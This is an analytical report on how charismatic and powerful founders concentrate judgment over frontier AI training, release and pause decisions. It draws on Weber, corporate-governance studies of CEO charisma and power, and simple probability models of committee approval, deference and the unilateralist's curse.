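# Charismatic leadership and the concentration of judgment over frontier AI decisions

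## Charismatic authority and who decides at frontier AI companies

Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional personal qualities, rather than on custom or legal office. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the idea its modern form, mostly with prophets and war heroes in mind, and management scholars adopted it in the 1970s to study company bosses. It is relevant to frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop models at or near the highest current level of capability, because a few founders and chief executives have much of the say over whether their firm trains such a model, releases it or holds it back. Their influence comes partly from their jobs and, for some, partly from their shares. It may also come from the belief that colleagues, directors and investors have in them, which is not written into any charter.

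### Weber's three types of authority

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever the reason. Authority is narrower and exists only where people obey a command as a command, at least partly because they think the person giving it has a right to. In Weber's example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if it can give them orders and expect them to obey whatever the orders contain.

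Weber classified authority by why people accept it. Legal-rational authority rests on belief in rules and in the right of office-holders to command under them. People obey the impersonal rules rather than the official, and only within the scope of the office. A tax inspector, for example, can demand to see accounts but not personal favours. Traditional authority rests on belief in customs that people believe have always existed, and which also bind the chief who benefits from them. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's sanctity, heroism or exemplary character, and on trust in whatever that person reveals or orders.

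The word charisma, meaning "gift of grace", comes from early Christian writing. Weber used it without praise or blame. His definition depends only on how followers regard the leader, so his examples include shamans and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, even though Weber thought Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler.

This makes charismatic authority fragile. It lasts only while followers recognise it, and they want proof. A leader who goes a long time without success is likely to lose it, especially if followers stop benefiting from the leadership. Weber gave the example of Chinese emperors who had to do public penance, or even abdicate, after droughts and floods. He also observed that no prophet ever thought his gift depended on the crowd's opinion of it. Such leaders regard recognition as their followers' duty, and see anyone who withholds it as failing in that duty. An objection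 that a committee would record as a difference of opinion can therefore look like disloyalty in such a group.

Weber's pure type of charismatic authority has no salaries, careers, fixed areas of responsibility, appointments or dismissals, and owning property does not entitle anyone to command. No AI company looks like that, but Weber expected real cases to mix his types of authority, and he meant the types as tools for identifying the elements of each case. A chief executive can hold a legal office and also inspire belief that goes well beyond it, and the staff may be unable to tell which of the two they are obeying.

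Routinization is Weber's term for the conversion of a leader's personal authority into lasting rules, offices or traditions. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization*, charismatic authority cannot directly survive the loss of the leader, so a group that wants to last needs an orderly way to decide who holds power. The group must face this question when the leader dies or leaves, and Weber described several forms of succession. Followers also push for routinization earlier, since most eventually want a secure living and a settled rank. At an AI company, a published rule for testing dangerous models would count as routinization if it bound the next chief executive as firmly as the present one.

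### Charisma and the things people mistake for it

Weber left later researchers the problem of saying what the charismatic gift is and how to detect it other than by its effects. Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Charisma* (2016) and found that most scholars had defined charisma as some unknown quality or ability. Many had defined it by its results, calling leaders charismatic if they have extraordinary effects on followers. A study that uses this kind of definition will always find that charisma works.

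Antonakis and colleagues instead define charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". They borrow the idea of a signal from economics, where it means a visible act, partly meant to communicate, that other people use to judge what they cannot see. The leader justifies a mission by appeal to right and wrong, makes it vivid with metaphor and story, and shows conviction through emotion. Listeners who share these values start to credit the leader with courage, wisdom and competence, but Antonakis and colleagues do not assume that they are right to do so. They also accept the odd implication that a person can be charismatic and have no influence, because nobody responds to the signal.

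Weber defined charisma by how followers see a leader, whereas Antonakis and colleagues leave followers' impressions out of the definition because they regard them as a result of what the leader does. The two views disagree less than they appear to, because charisma in the modern sense is a kind of behaviour, while charismatic authority is the standing that such behaviour sometimes wins. The distinction affects how AI executives can be studied, since anyone can examine their speeches and essays, but only people close to the company can observe how far colleagues defer to them.

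Surveys of employees do not solve this problem. The University of Lausanne's notice for a later lecture by Antonakis, *Charisma is a costly signal*, gives his view that researchers should never use questionnaires to measure charisma as a cause, and should rely on experiments or observed behaviour instead. An employee who rates the boss usually already knows whether the company is thriving, and good results can raise the rating.

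Studies of executives often use narcissism, overconfidence or formal power as a proxy for charisma, but each can occur without it. Narcissism is a personality trait that combines an inflated sense of one's own importance with a desire for admiration. Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgment than one's record warrants. Formal power is the right to decide, which comes from an office, a contract or a block of votes. A shy majority shareholder can overrule everyone without being inspiring, and a scientist who inspires a whole laboratory by talking about duty may still estimate the odds accurately. The remedies also differ. Outside forecasts may correct a chief executive's overconfidence, and a change of charter can reduce their formal power, but neither does much if the directors have come to trust that person's judgment above their own.

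That sort of trust seems to matter most when results are hard to judge. A London School of Economics blog post on how charismatic leaders reach the top job describes research in which charisma made the biggest difference when signals of performance were unclear. It helped less when the signals were clear, but it still helped, and it could win leaders the benefit of the doubt even when their organisation was doing badly. None of this work concerned AI companies. But the evidence on whether a new model is safe enough to release is about as unclear as any an executive has to act on, because a reckless release may do no visible harm for years and a cautious delay leaves no evidence of the accident it prevented.

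### What a board does

The board of directors is the formal check on a chief executive. Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, the board directs the company's business and leaves daily operations to managers. It appoints the chief executive and sets their pay, approves the largest commitments, and oversees risk. Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests ahead of their own. Most directors work part-time, and much of what they know about the company comes from the executives they oversee.

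A majority of a company's directors can usually vote to dismiss its chief executive without proving misconduct, though the contract may entitle the executive to compensation. The executive loses the office and its powers to instruct staff, sign contracts and speak for the company, but keeps any shares and does not automatically lose a seat on the board. Nor can the vote take away the executive's standing with employees and investors. In Weber's terms, dismissal is an act of legal authority, and its effects are limited to what that authority controls. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days.

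Boards are also vulnerable to domination by one member, even though their directors are formally equal. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, in his introduction to the 1947 English translation of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, noted a very strong tendency for one member of any such body to become first among equals, if not the actual chief. He gave the growing dominance of British prime ministers over their cabinets as an example. This report calls the end point of that tendency concentration of judgment, meaning that one person's assessment settles a decision, whether by formal right or because others defer. A company's documents show who holds the formal right but reveal very little about deference, and a board with every legal power it needs can still leave one person's assessment unchallenged.

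### The decisions at stake

Four kinds of decision matter most. The earliest is whether to start a training run, which produces a new model and can occupy a large part of a company's computing power for weeks or months. Once the model exists, staff can use it internally, thieves can try to steal it, and the money already spent makes it harder to shelve.

The next decision is whether and how to release the model. A company can limit a release by offering the model only to selected customers or by blocking some of its abilities. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of the risk of cyberattacks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that this hurt the company commercially. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is the only form of release nobody can reverse, because anyone can keep a copy.

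A pause, meaning a halt or slowdown in development, puts a company at a greater disadvantage when fewer of its rivals join in. Calling for a pause is much easier than ordering one. Amodei said "We need to slow down" in a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), but that statement alone did not commit any company to anything.

The last decision is whether to disclose an incident, such as a theft or a model's dangerous behaviour in testing. It draws less attention than the others, but they partly depend on it, because directors and officials cannot object to something they have never heard about.

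Leading the technical work at an AI company does not bring the final say over its major decisions. Amodei led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI before he left to help found Anthropic, and The Decoder reported him as saying that people at the top made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and release. He left because he had lost trust in the leadership, so his account needs some caution, but the division of labour he describes would be ordinary in most companies.

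Until recently, frontier AI companies faced few outside constraints. When Amodei appeared on *60 Minutes* in November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies and their leaders largely to police themselves. By July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the US government had twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios described both interventions as improvised. A chief executive's approval therefore no longer always settles whether a model is released, though both interventions concerned access to models that already existed.

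### Who leads the companies

| Company | Leader, December 2026 | Part in the founding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Co-founder, 2015 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Co-founder, 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | Co-founder of DeepMind, 2010; Google bought it in 2014 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Founder, 2023 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive; Alexandr Wang heads its AI work | Zuckerberg co-founded the company as Facebook, 2004; Wang is not a founder |

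So all five have a founder in charge. Hassabis's position differs most from the others' because he answers to the management of Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet.

Amodei has said more than once that this situation makes him uneasy. In a podcast interview, he spoke of "a certain randomness" in how a few people come to lead such fast-growing companies, and of a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). When the presenter of the *60 Minutes* interview asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered that no one had (Rogelberg, 2025, *Fortune*). In September 2026 he again objected to private control of the technology and suggested joint governance rather than control by government alone (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private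 Companies*). Two months later, he wrote in a post that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Remarks like these are weak evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions. They may be sincere, and they could also work as a signal in the sense that Antonakis and colleagues describe, since an executive who publicly worries about having too much power can seem safe to trust with it. His support for a federal agency with the power to block a model's release, which Axios reported, counts for more because such an agency would take a decision away from him.

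Fame does not prove charisma in Weber's sense either. An unnamed Anthropic investor described Amodei as more like a religious leader than a chief executive, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the technology outlet The Information. This is only one person's impression, and an investor is not obviously a follower. A more useful anecdote in the same article describes a closed meeting where a director proposed a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI. Amodei refused on the spot, and the campaign never happened. The decision may simply have been his to make, he may have persuaded the room that the stakes this time were existential, or people who still disagreed and could have insisted may have given way because of who he was. Only the last would be charismatic authority. The anecdote does not show which explanation is right, and magazine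 covers and large audiences are even weaker evidence.

### The question for research

A leader's standing can improve decisions, but it can also disable the checks on them. Antonakis and colleagues argue that a leader's signals can help people coordinate when each is unsure what the others will do. A chief executive with loyal staff and patient investors is also better placed to give up revenue for safety. But the trust that lets a chief executive shelve a profitable model over investors' protests would also let them release a dangerous one over the safety staff's protests. Most of the research on this comes from ordinary companies, where a bad decision tends to show up in the accounts and the next chief executive can often repair it. It is uncertain how much of that research applies to a decision that may be impossible to reverse.

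## What studies of charismatic and powerful chief executives have found

Researchers disagree about how much the chief executive of an ordinary company matters. Board Agenda's *Do we overestimate the impact of CEOs on company performance* (2021) described work by Bris and Zargari, who concluded that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variability in stock returns. They also objected that earlier studies had not ruled out chance. If a thousand chief executives chose their strategies by tossing coins, a few would still have excellent records, and people would look for reasons for their success. However, the 2% figure describes ordinary variation across many companies, and does not rule out a large effect from one person's decision.

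Public reputations are a poor guide to a leader's real effect. In Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO*, Rakesh Khurana of Harvard Business School gave the example of Lee Iacocca, who became famous for saving the carmaker Chrysler single-handedly. Most people forgot that the federal government had guaranteed a $2 billion loan and that the car workers' union had made concessions. Khurana also studied how 850 American companies chose their chief executives. According to strategy+business' *Reconsidering the Charismatic CEO*, he found that companies favoured people whose fame and personality impressed analysts and the business press, even if their experience did not suit the company's needs. Economic conditions and industry trends affected performance more than any single executive did, but stock-market professionals often thought otherwise. Fanelli, Misangyi and Tosi (2009) quote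 an analyst who welcomed AT&T's new head in 1997 as the "superstar CEO" that the company needed.

### Charisma and company performance

In an influential early study published in 2001, Waldman and colleagues had managers at 48 Fortune 500 companies rate their chief executive's charisma, then compared the ratings with profits. The relationship was weak overall, but charisma predicted higher profits at companies whose managers saw their business environment as uncertain. This fits the idea that people look to a leader most when they do not know what to do. However, 48 companies is a small sample for a result that holds in only some of them.

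Tosi, Misangyi and colleagues (2004), in *CEO charisma, compensation, and firm performance*, followed Fortune 500 companies over ten years and had finance chiefs and heads of human resources rate the chief executives' charisma. Chief executives with higher ratings received more total pay, but their companies did no better on any of the performance measures. Charisma was related to shareholder value only when conditions were highly uncertain. They concluded that charismatic chief executives seem able to influence their own pay and the share price. They did not control for each company's earlier performance, so charisma may have raised the share price, or success may have made the chief executive seem charismatic.

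That second possibility is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. It makes charisma ratings hard to trust when the raters know the company's results. Measuring charisma before performance does not solve the problem if the company was already thriving.

Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues (2006), in *Does CEO charisma matter*, used timing to separate cause from effect. They collected 770 surveys from the top managers of 128 large American companies and compared the ratings of each chief executive's charisma with the company's earlier and later results. Good performance predicted a later reputation for charisma, but a reputation for charisma did not predict later performance. An objective measure of uncertainty made no difference to this result, so the study did not confirm the pattern that Waldman and colleagues had reported. A study of 128 companies could miss a modest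 benefit, but this is the best evidence here on whether charisma leads to performance or the reverse, and it suggests that a good part of executive charisma is a by-product of success.

A later study of 150 German companies also found no direct link between a chief executive's charisma and performance, but strategy+business reported that it did find an indirect one. Companies with more charismatic chief executives tended to have a stronger sense of shared identity among staff and more inspiring managers at lower levels, both of which were associated with better results. However, the survey measured charisma partly by asking employees whether their chief executive clearly understood where the company was going, and employees of a successful company have an obvious reason to say yes.

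Results are more favourable in studies of leaders in general. In a meta-analysis, Banks and colleagues pooled 76 studies covering 36,031 people and found that aspects of charismatic leadership predicted how well supervisors rated people's work, how helpful people were beyond their formal duties, and how well groups or organisations performed. A team leader can affect these things every day, whereas most employees of a large company rarely meet the chief executive. Pooling studies also doesn't remove a bias that they share.

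Experiments avoid reverse causation because the researcher decides who hears the charismatic leader. *Just Words?* reports field and laboratory experiments in which people doing paid tasks heard motivational speeches in different styles, and a charismatic style could raise their effort. So charisma can cause better performance, at least on a clear task over a short time. These experiments don't show whether charisma improves a leader's choice of task, which matters because staff who work harder on a bad plan may only complete it sooner.

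### Charisma and investors

The evidence that charisma affects investors is stronger. Flynn and Staw (2004), in *Lend me your wallets*, compared companies that had charismatic leaders with similar companies that did not. Shares in the companies with charismatic leaders rose more, even after the researchers allowed for corporate performance, and the gap was wider in difficult economic conditions.

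*Lend me your wallets* also reports an experiment about a struggling company, which varied how prominent the leader's charisma was and how good the company's prospects of recovery were. Participants invested more after a charismatic appeal, especially when recovery looked harder or when they had been given some of the company's stock at the start. The paper suggests that charismatic leadership may have changed followers' willingness to take risks in general. If so, investors may become less cautious when they most need to be careful.

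Jacquart and Antonakis (2015) found a similar pattern in how leaders are chosen, using data on American presidential elections and an experiment about chief executives. Charisma mattered most when performance was hard to judge.

Because charisma sways investors, the share price is a doubtful measure of what charismatic leaders achieve. A share price is roughly what investors think a company's future profits are worth today, so it can rise when a leader's manner makes them more hopeful, even if the business has not improved. Investors may instead be correctly spotting talent that has not yet shown up in the accounts, and a rising price alone does not show which is happening. Either way, a company with a high share price can raise more money and hire more people, so a chief executive who inspires investors can get the means to carry out a plan before anyone knows whether it is a good one.

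### Power and the spread of results

Formal power is easier to study than charisma because it does not depend on anyone's impressions. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, asked whether powerful chief executives make results more variable, rather than better or worse on average. They reasoned that colleagues who share a decision will often compromise, which softens any one person's mistakes, and that both very good and very bad ideas are more likely to be adopted when the chief executive decides alone.

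The study covered 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, excluding banks and utilities, from 1992 to 1999. It used three signs of a chief executive's power: having founded the company, being the only executive on its board, and holding several top titles at once. A founder was chief executive in 9% of the yearly observations.

In the main test, the researchers first estimated the return each company's shares should have earned given the movement of the whole market. They then measured how far the actual return differed from this estimate in either direction, and checked whether the differences were larger where the chief executive had more power. They allowed for the company's size, age, debt and industry, and for how many shares the chief executive owned.

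The prediction errors were about 18.5% larger when a founder was in charge, and about 4.6% larger when the chief executive was the only executive on the board. Holding several titles made no clear difference to stock returns. A simpler comparison ranked companies by how powerful their chief executives were. The top fifth included both the best and the worst performers, and their average returns were about twice as spread out as those of the bottom fifth.

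This pattern could arise even if power had no effect on performance. Some chief executives may become powerful because they are excellent at running a company and others because they are excellent at office politics, so powerful leaders would include both very good and very bad ones. Each company's results should then be steadily good or steadily bad. But Adams and colleagues found that results under powerful chief executives also fluctuated more over time within the same company. Stock returns were about 22% more volatile under a founder. After further tests for reverse causation, the researchers concluded that the evidence was consistent with power causing the variability.

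The effect of a chief executive's power depended heavily on the industry. Adams and colleagues used ratings of how much freedom managers have in each industry, which depends on things like regulation, competition and the need for expensive equipment. In industries where managers had little freedom, power had virtually no effect on the variability of stock returns. Where they had a lot, all three signs of power were associated with more variable returns. Frontier AI would probably rank high for freedom because it has had few legal constraints and its products are new, although its enormous spending on computers would lower its rating.

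They also found that results were no more variable when the chief executive helped choose new directors, possibly because outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company, whoever picks them. If so, appointing directors more independently may not bring more people into the actual decision.

None of this directly concerns charisma. Adams and colleagues focused on formal position and said that their evidence did not cover every kind of power. A founder may also have the loyalty of the staff, unusual technical knowledge or a talent for risky ideas, and the study cannot show which of these widens the spread of results.

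More recent work shows that power can also have the opposite effect. Gong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns*, studied 3,180 acquisitions that American companies announced between 1996 and 2023. They scored the power of each buyer's chief executive with five indicators, such as whether the person also chaired the board, and measured how the buyer's share price moved when it announced the deal. Investors' reactions were less extreme when the chief executive was more powerful. A one-standard-deviation rise in power, which is a fairly typical difference between chief executives, went with share-price gains about 5.7% smaller and losses about 5.1% smaller. Longer-term results after the merger also varied less among companies with more powerful chief executives.

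Gong and colleagues attribute this pattern to fear of visible failure. A failed acquisition is public, and a chief executive can lose their reputation or job over it, so one with enough power to choose the deals will avoid the riskiest. The pattern was stronger when markets were volatile and weaker after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened oversight of American companies. They suggest that power may increase variability in routine decisions and reduce it in highly visible ones.

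It is hard to say which side of that line an AI model release falls on. The launch is very public, but the failure that matters may be rare, delayed or difficult to trace. The argument also applies only if the chief executive worries about losing the job. A founder whom nobody can dismiss has less of that worry, although many founders care a great deal about their reputations.

### Why a wider spread can matter when the average is the same

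Two hypothetical companies, A and B, make decisions with the same average result, +10 on some scale of benefit. Results at both follow a bell curve, but Company B's are 22% more spread out, the size of the difference that Adams and colleagues found for founders. In this example, any result below −20 is an irreversible disaster.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | +10 | +10 |
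| Spread (standard deviation) | 10 | 12.2 |
| Chance that one decision is a disaster | about 1 in 740 | about 1 in 140 |
| Chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions | 13% | 50% |

A spread only 22% wider makes a disaster about five times as likely, because small changes in spread greatly change the odds of results far from the average. Company B also has more spectacular successes. In ordinary business these can offset the failures, so an investor who owns shares in hundreds of such companies has little reason to prefer A to B. But later successes cannot make up for an irreversible disaster, which the company or its victims may not survive.

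The numbers are only an illustration. The 22% comes from monthly stock returns, not single decisions. Extreme results are more common in stock markets than a bell curve implies. If the same is true of company decisions, the second company's risk would still be higher than the first's, but less than five times as high. The example also assumes that both companies have the same average results, which supporters of strong founders would dispute.

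### The case for strong founders

Founders do well in much of this research. Adams and colleagues found that founder-led companies in their sample earned a return on assets (profit as a percentage of total assets) about 1.7 percentage points higher than other companies, after allowing for other differences. The sample average was 5.4%. Investors also valued founder-led companies more highly relative to their assets.

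Fahlenbrach (2009) found that founders ran 11% of the largest public American companies, and that these companies spent more on research and equipment and made acquisitions closer to their main business. An investor holding shares in all of them from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% after accounting for other features of the companies and their leaders. That period includes the crash in technology shares that began in 2000, whereas the data of Adams and colleagues stop just before it. The founders' companies may have done better partly because founders understand the business unusually well and are more willing to wait for results.

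Later work on how founders manage is less flattering. Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun (2017) used interviews to score companies on everyday management, such as how they set targets and monitor production, and found that founder-led companies scored worse on average than others. Both results may be right, because many of these companies were much smaller than those Fahlenbrach studied, and the few founders who still run giant corporations are an unusual group.

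Survivorship bias arises when failures drop out of the data before anyone counts them. If ten founders each make a reckless bet, and eight lose their companies while two reach the Fortune 500, a researcher who starts from that list will see only the two successes. Adams and colleagues chose their companies from the 1998 list and then looked back to 1992, so companies that collapsed in between could not appear. They argued that this strengthened their finding about variability, because the missing companies were probably the most volatile. But the same gap could make founders' average performance look better than it is.

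Reverse causation is a problem in studies of founders too. Boards and investors are more likely to keep a founder whose company is doing well, which would exaggerate the founder's contribution. But a founder may also step aside once success is secure, which would hide some of that contribution. Sudden deaths and serious illnesses among chief executives allow a better test, because the company's results seldom cause them.

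There is therefore real evidence that founders perform well as chief executives, at least for the shareholders of large companies that survived. This evidence supports giving founders time and room to pursue ideas that other people undervalue, but it is much weaker support for letting a founder overrule others on a question it doesn't cover, such as how likely a new model is to help someone make a biological weapon.

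### Overconfidence and the rewards of risk

Burkhard, Siren and colleagues (2023), in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, pooled 199 studies and found that companies with overconfident chief executives performed better on average, partly because these executives took more strategic risks, which tended to improve performance. The relationship between overconfidence and performance was generally stronger where managers had more freedom to act. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, also pooled earlier studies and found that the two were positively related.

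One plausible explanation is that many managers are too cautious from the shareholders' point of view. A manager can lose a job over one failed project, while shareholders can spread their money across many companies and gain from the few big successes. An executive who underestimates the danger may partly offset this excess caution by taking risks that shareholders want.

Researchers often classify chief executives as overconfident if they keep stock options that most people would have cashed in. But some of these executives may know that the business is doing well, and when good results follow, their well-founded confidence will look like overconfidence that paid off. Survivorship bias also affects the results, because companies that overconfident leaders have ruined soon stop producing data.

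Miao and colleagues also found that the benefit was stronger in countries where people are more comfortable with uncertainty, and in countries where people are less willing to accept large differences in power. The second result may mean that overconfidence does less damage when subordinates feel able to object, although a comparison between countries cannot establish that about any particular company.

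### How far the findings apply to frontier AI companies

The results on reputation probably apply to AI companies, since nothing about the technology makes success less likely to create an impression of charisma, or investors less likely to respond to a stirring account of the future. An AI chief executive whose models have sold well may earn a reputation for good judgment in general, including about danger. But sales and benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well that person estimates the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

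The finding about variability is more tentative, but it fits AI companies in some respects, because they are young, their founders are prominent, and their managers have had a lot of freedom. Greater variability also means some unusually good decisions, and the research gives no reason to assume that powerful leaders always favour speed.

The evidence on average performance is much harder to apply because the studies measured profits, share prices and returns on assets. Harm to outsiders affects these figures only if the company has to pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, and even then shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who owned no shares in the company that built it. The average benefits of overconfidence and founder control could therefore be real and still be a poor guide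 to how much risk a frontier AI company should take.

Spreading risk across companies also works less well for frontier AI. When one ordinary company in a portfolio fails, the others usually carry on, and their gains can cover the loss. A serious enough AI accident would do damage beyond the company that caused it, and another company's caution could not undo that damage.

There are also too few frontier AI companies for the same kind of study. With five companies and no catastrophe on record, a researcher could not estimate how a leader's power affects the chance of catastrophe. Near misses and records of internal disagreements would be more informative than share prices, but the companies hold most of that evidence.

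## How errors differ when one person decides and when several do

Even without data from inside AI companies, simple probability can show how individual mistakes become a company's mistakes, and how much this depends on whether the people who approve a decision judge it independently.

### One judge, two judges or three

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) assumes that everyone who evaluates projects sometimes rejects a good one or accepts a bad one. It compares two ways of organising a pair of judges. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a polyarchy, either can approve it alone, so a project that one rejects gets another chance with the other. The judges tell each other only yes or no. They all want the same thing, so every failure in the model is an honest mistake.

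Suppose each judge at an AI company independently approves a safe release with probability 0.8 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2. If two judges must both approve, a dangerous release gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If either judge's approval is enough, it gets through unless both reject it, which gives a probability of 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36. If a majority of three must approve, it gets through when all three approve (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008) or when exactly two do, which can happen in three ways (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096), for a total of 0.104. The same steps give the figures for safe releases.

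| Rule | Chance that a safe release gets through | Chance that a dangerous release gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Two judges, both must approve | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Two judges, either may approve | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Majority of three | 0.896 | 0.104 |

Compared with relying on one judge, requiring two approvals cuts dangerous releases to a fifth but raises the share of safe releases blocked from 20% to 36%. A majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than one judge, but takes up three people's time.

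### When a second approval is worth having

Suppose also that 10% of proposed releases are dangerous, that a dangerous release causes a loss of H, and that blocking a safe one causes a loss of G. With one judge, 2% of all proposals end in a dangerous release (0.1 × 0.2) and 18% in a blocked safe one (0.9 × 0.2), so the average loss per proposal is 0.02H + 0.18G. With two required approvals, it is 0.004H + 0.324G. The second approval therefore reduces the average loss from dangerous releases by 0.016H but adds 0.144G from blocked safe ones, so it is worthwhile when H is more than 9G.

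The 9 comes from the cases where the judges disagree. A second judge changes the outcome only by objecting to something the first has approved. Because the two are equally reliable, their opinions cancel out, which leaves the original odds of nine safe releases to one dangerous one. Blocking is then right if one dangerous release would do more harm than blocking nine safe ones. Sah and Stiglitz explain their general result in the same way, saying that a second review is useful if the organisation would want to reject a project on which the reviewers disagreed.

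Each approval from such a judge multiplies the odds that a release is safe by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), to 36 to 1 after one approval and 144 to 1 after two. If H is more than 144G, even two approvals are not enough to justify a release. If H were 10,000 times G, the company would need six approvals and no objections, and only about a quarter of safe releases would pass. Better tests would help much more than extra judges. Two judges who each approved 95% of safe models and 1% of dangerous ones would meet the same standard while letting through 90% of safe releases.

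For more ordinary stakes, where H is between 2.25G and 36G, a majority of three has the lowest average cost of the four rules in the table. This fits the finding in *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually inefficient. Sah and Stiglitz later showed, in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), that a committee should require more of its members to agree as bad projects become more common or more costly. So a company might reasonably let one person approve a minor update but require several approvals for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

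### What deference does to a committee

All these figures depend on the judges deciding independently. Suppose instead that with probability c every member of the committee repeats the leader's view, and that otherwise they all judge independently. Under the two-person rule, a dangerous release now gets through with probability 0.2c + 0.04(1 − c). At c = 0.5 that is 12%, three times the rate without deference. At c = 1 it is 20%, the same as if the leader decided alone. Charisma can therefore remove a committee's value as a check, because two people still sign but only the leader has judged the release.

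Such a committee is no worse at judging than its leader. It also blocks fewer safe releases, and if H is below 9G, the deference helps. But directors and officials may rely on the committee too much, thinking that a dangerous release has a 4% chance of getting through when the true figure is 12%.

Adding members does little to help when the leader's opinion is often the only one. If five members judge independently, each wrongly approves a fifth of dangerous releases, and all must agree, about 0.03% of dangerous releases get through. If the leader's opinion is the only one half the time (c = 0.5), the figure is about 10%, because the leader also wrongly approves a fifth of dangerous releases. Adding more members cannot bring the rate below 0.2c.

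Deference does less harm if members defer separately rather than all at once. If each of the leader's four colleagues has a separate 50% chance of copying the leader, the rate falls to 2.6%, since any one of them can stop the release by objecting. If one colleague never deferred, the rate could not exceed 4%, even if the others always did. So one reliably independent person with a veto can be worth more than several additional members.

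Deference also reduces disagreement in the voting record. Two independent judges like these would disagree on 32% of proposals, but at c = 0.5 they would disagree on only 16%. A long run of unanimous decisions is therefore a warning sign, although it could also mean that the cases were easy or the judges very good. Comparing the members' votes with opinions they wrote down before the leader spoke would be more informative.

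### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared mistakes

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the classic argument for group decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. A group chooses between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote, every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the group's chance of being right rises with its size and approaches certainty. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives an example in which each member is right 80% of the time and a majority vote among 13 members is right more than 99% of the time. If members are usually wrong, however, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

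The theorem works because different people make different mistakes, so those who are wrong tend to be outvoted. Surprisingly little copying of a leader can undo this. In one of the thirteen theorems, each member of a large group copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. If the leader and the members are each right 60% of the time on their own, and members copy the leader just 20% of the time, the majority is right no more often than the leader. When the leader is wrong, 80% of members still think for themselves and 60% of those are right, but they make up only 48% of the group.

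A group can withstand more copying of its leader when its members are more accurate. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) calculates the limit, building on a model from *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong). If members judging on their own would approve 80% of safe releases and 20% of dangerous ones, the majority in a large enough group will almost always be right, even when the leader is wrong, as long as members copy the leader less than 37.5% of the time.

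People can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that secret ballots do not make votes statistically independent, because voters may share evidence, methods and ways of thinking. Suppose half of all dangerous models are so obviously dangerous that no judge approves them, and each judge approves 40% of the rest. Each judge then approves 20% of dangerous models overall, but two judges both approve 8%, twice the 4% expected if their judgments were independent.

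The people who approve a release at an AI company are likely to read the same test results. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, a second reviewer adds little protection, even one who is unafraid to disagree with a dominant leader. Replacing that leader would not solve this problem, but giving the second reviewer a separate set of tests might.

### When any one company can act

Several companies can build similar models, so one company's decision to hold back does not bind the others. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations where each of several agents can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all the agents care only about the common good, the action happens as soon as one of them overestimates its value enough. This becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. The paper's example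 is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought it harmless, when many others could have done the same.

If each of N companies has a probability p of wrongly approving a dangerous release, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five companies and one judge at each (p = 0.2), that chance is 67%. If every company requires two independent approvals (p = 0.04), it falls to 18%. If deference between the two approvers raises each company's rate to 12%, it is 47%.

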